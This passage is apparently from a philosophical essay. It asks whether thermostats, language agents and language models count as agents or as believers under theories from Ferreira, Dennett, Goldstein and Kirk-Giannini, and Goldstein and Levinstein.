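- selection of behaviour within constraints
- feedback and revision

The thermostat fails because it lacks any appraisal. For Ferreira, appraisal means evaluating an input in light of something else that the system keeps or predicts, and weighing how much it matters instead of testing a fixed rule. A thermostat keeps its set point but only compares the temperature with it. It gets half marks for feedback and revision, enough to pass on that feature, because it senses the effects of its own switching, although Ferreira points out that no outcome changes how it behaves next time.

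Ferreira classifies the thermostat as a "delegated system" but not an agent. The set point counts as a minimal mandate because it records what someone has told the device to do on their behalf. Ferreira classifies a chatbot with no memory between conversations the same way. In Ferreira's view, the chatbot becomes an agent if it gains a memory that affects what it brings up later and weighs the likely consequences before using a tool.

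Even this lower limit has borderline cases. Some heating controllers run harder the further the room is from its target, and also keep a running total of past errors. Their response is graded and depends on something they have stored, so they come close to meeting both conditions for appraisal. Ferreira could answer that a total of past errors does not measure how much anything matters. The paper's scheme allows for such disputes, since anyone who applies it is supposed to mark a close score when it could change the result.

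*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agent systems, draws the line elsewhere. It defines an agent as a system that organises perception, memory of its state, reasoning, action and adaptation to feedback around a task. This excludes fixed scripts that carry on regardless of what they observe. A thermostat isn't such a script, since its switching depends on the temperature. If it fails the definition, the most likely reason is that it does no reasoning. The two definitions can give different results for the same machine without either being mistaken, because they serve different purposes. For the same reason, neither can show that McCarthy was wrong. Both also define agency rather than belief, and something could fail to be an agent in Ferreira's sense and still have a belief.

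### Language agents and the thermometer objection

Recent arguments about AI systems often start from theories of belief that philosophers developed for people and animals. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine whether existing machines have beliefs under each of the main theories, as part of an argument that things can go well or badly for some of these machines. Their main example is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with written records of its observations, goals and plans.

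In a simulated town called Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023, one such agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting the other residents and asking what they would like to do there, then used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it would be very hard to explain all these conversations without mentioning the party. The table gives their conclusions about language agents and applies the same theories to the thermostat:

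| What belief is, on the theory | Language agent | Simple thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| a tendency to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true | believes | apparently believes, if the tendency to switch is enough |
| whatever best makes sense of behaviour as rational | believes | does not, if its mechanism explains it at least as well |
| a set of tendencies that includes having certain experiences | borderline, if it has no experiences | borderline at most, if it has no experiences |
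| a stored representation that can be true or false and affects behaviour as beliefs usually do | believes | probably does not |
| a state with the role that psychology finds beliefs to have in humans | may not believe | does not |

The theory in the top row has the lowest limit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that, on this theory, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goals. That condition doesn't require learning, however, and a thermostat seems to meet it. Closing the switch would satisfy a desire for a warm room if the room were cold. The theory defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so once we grant the thermostat a desire, we need little more to grant it a belief.

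The second theory, interpretationism, has a similar problem. We can interpret a thermometer as wanting to display the temperature and believing that it is 20 degrees, so if being interpretable is enough for having beliefs, thermometers might count as believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that, for interpretationists such as Dennett, interpreting something as having beliefs must also explain it *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Under this condition, the party planner still has beliefs but the thermometer does not.

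Dennett needed the added condition to exclude his lectern, so it was not invented to let language agents count as believers. But it makes belief depend on how good the rival explanation is. Anyone can use the three-line rule that explains a thermostat, but the rival explanation of a language agent includes a vast number of calculations inside the language model, which don't help someone predict whom the agent will invite next. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* makes the related point that a correct description of a mechanism does not by itself make psychological explanations redundant, in reply to critics who say that language models are "just" predicting the next word.

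Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that a puppet has no beliefs, however lifelike its behaviour, because each of its movements can be explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. This reason does not exclude the thermostat, since an engineer thought about the switching rule but normally nobody thinks about each particular occasion when the switch closes.

They describe a range of behavioural complexity, from microbes and inanimate objects to adult humans, without setting a single lower limit for all machines. They place simple sensors near the microbes, self-driving cars further up, and language agents close to humans. They expect theories to differ about the cars, as theories already do about simple animals, and they doubt that even an interpretationist would find it helpful to credit an earthworm with beliefs. If language agents are that close to the top, we can classify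 them without knowing where the lower limit is. But similar complexity doesn't guarantee similarity in everything belief might require, and someone who thinks belief requires experience would place language agents differently.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use a list of conditions instead of a single range. Under the five they take from leading theories of representation, internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, and they mention thermometers only as an example of things that carry information.

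A thermostat meets several of these conditions. Its metal strip carries information about the temperature and moves the switch. The strip bends further as the air gets warmer, so it shares a very simple structure with the temperature, and manufacturers keep making such strips because they work. But the thermostat does no reasoning. By contrast, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and could read the contents of all 64 squares from its internal states with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein still leave open whether language models have beliefs, because they are unsure whether the models' tendencies to act are stable enough. They also mention that our present concepts may give no definite answer about such systems.

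Researchers can measure the gain from ascribing beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that viewing early language models as having beliefs is not necessarily productive, while highly capable ones behave coherently enough for their beliefs to predict what they do. This is good evidence that ascribing beliefs can become more useful from one generation of systems to the next. The paper accepts that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything, as Searle denied that thermostats do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest form of the opposite view, on which we can credit a language model with mental states, as we do animals, without implying that those states are equivalent to ours.

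A low limit for belief may mislead people more about language models than about thermostats. A comment under *the intentional stance llms edition*, a LessWrong post, counts almost any sensor in a circuit as enough for intentionality, which is about as low as the limit can go. A thermometer wired to a light that comes on above freezing would qualify. The comment adds that this is harmless, because hardly anyone who hears that a thermostat "wants" a certain temperature will conclude that it can make long-term plans. But many people will take "it believes" to imply much more when they hear it about a chatbot. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites a survey of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious.
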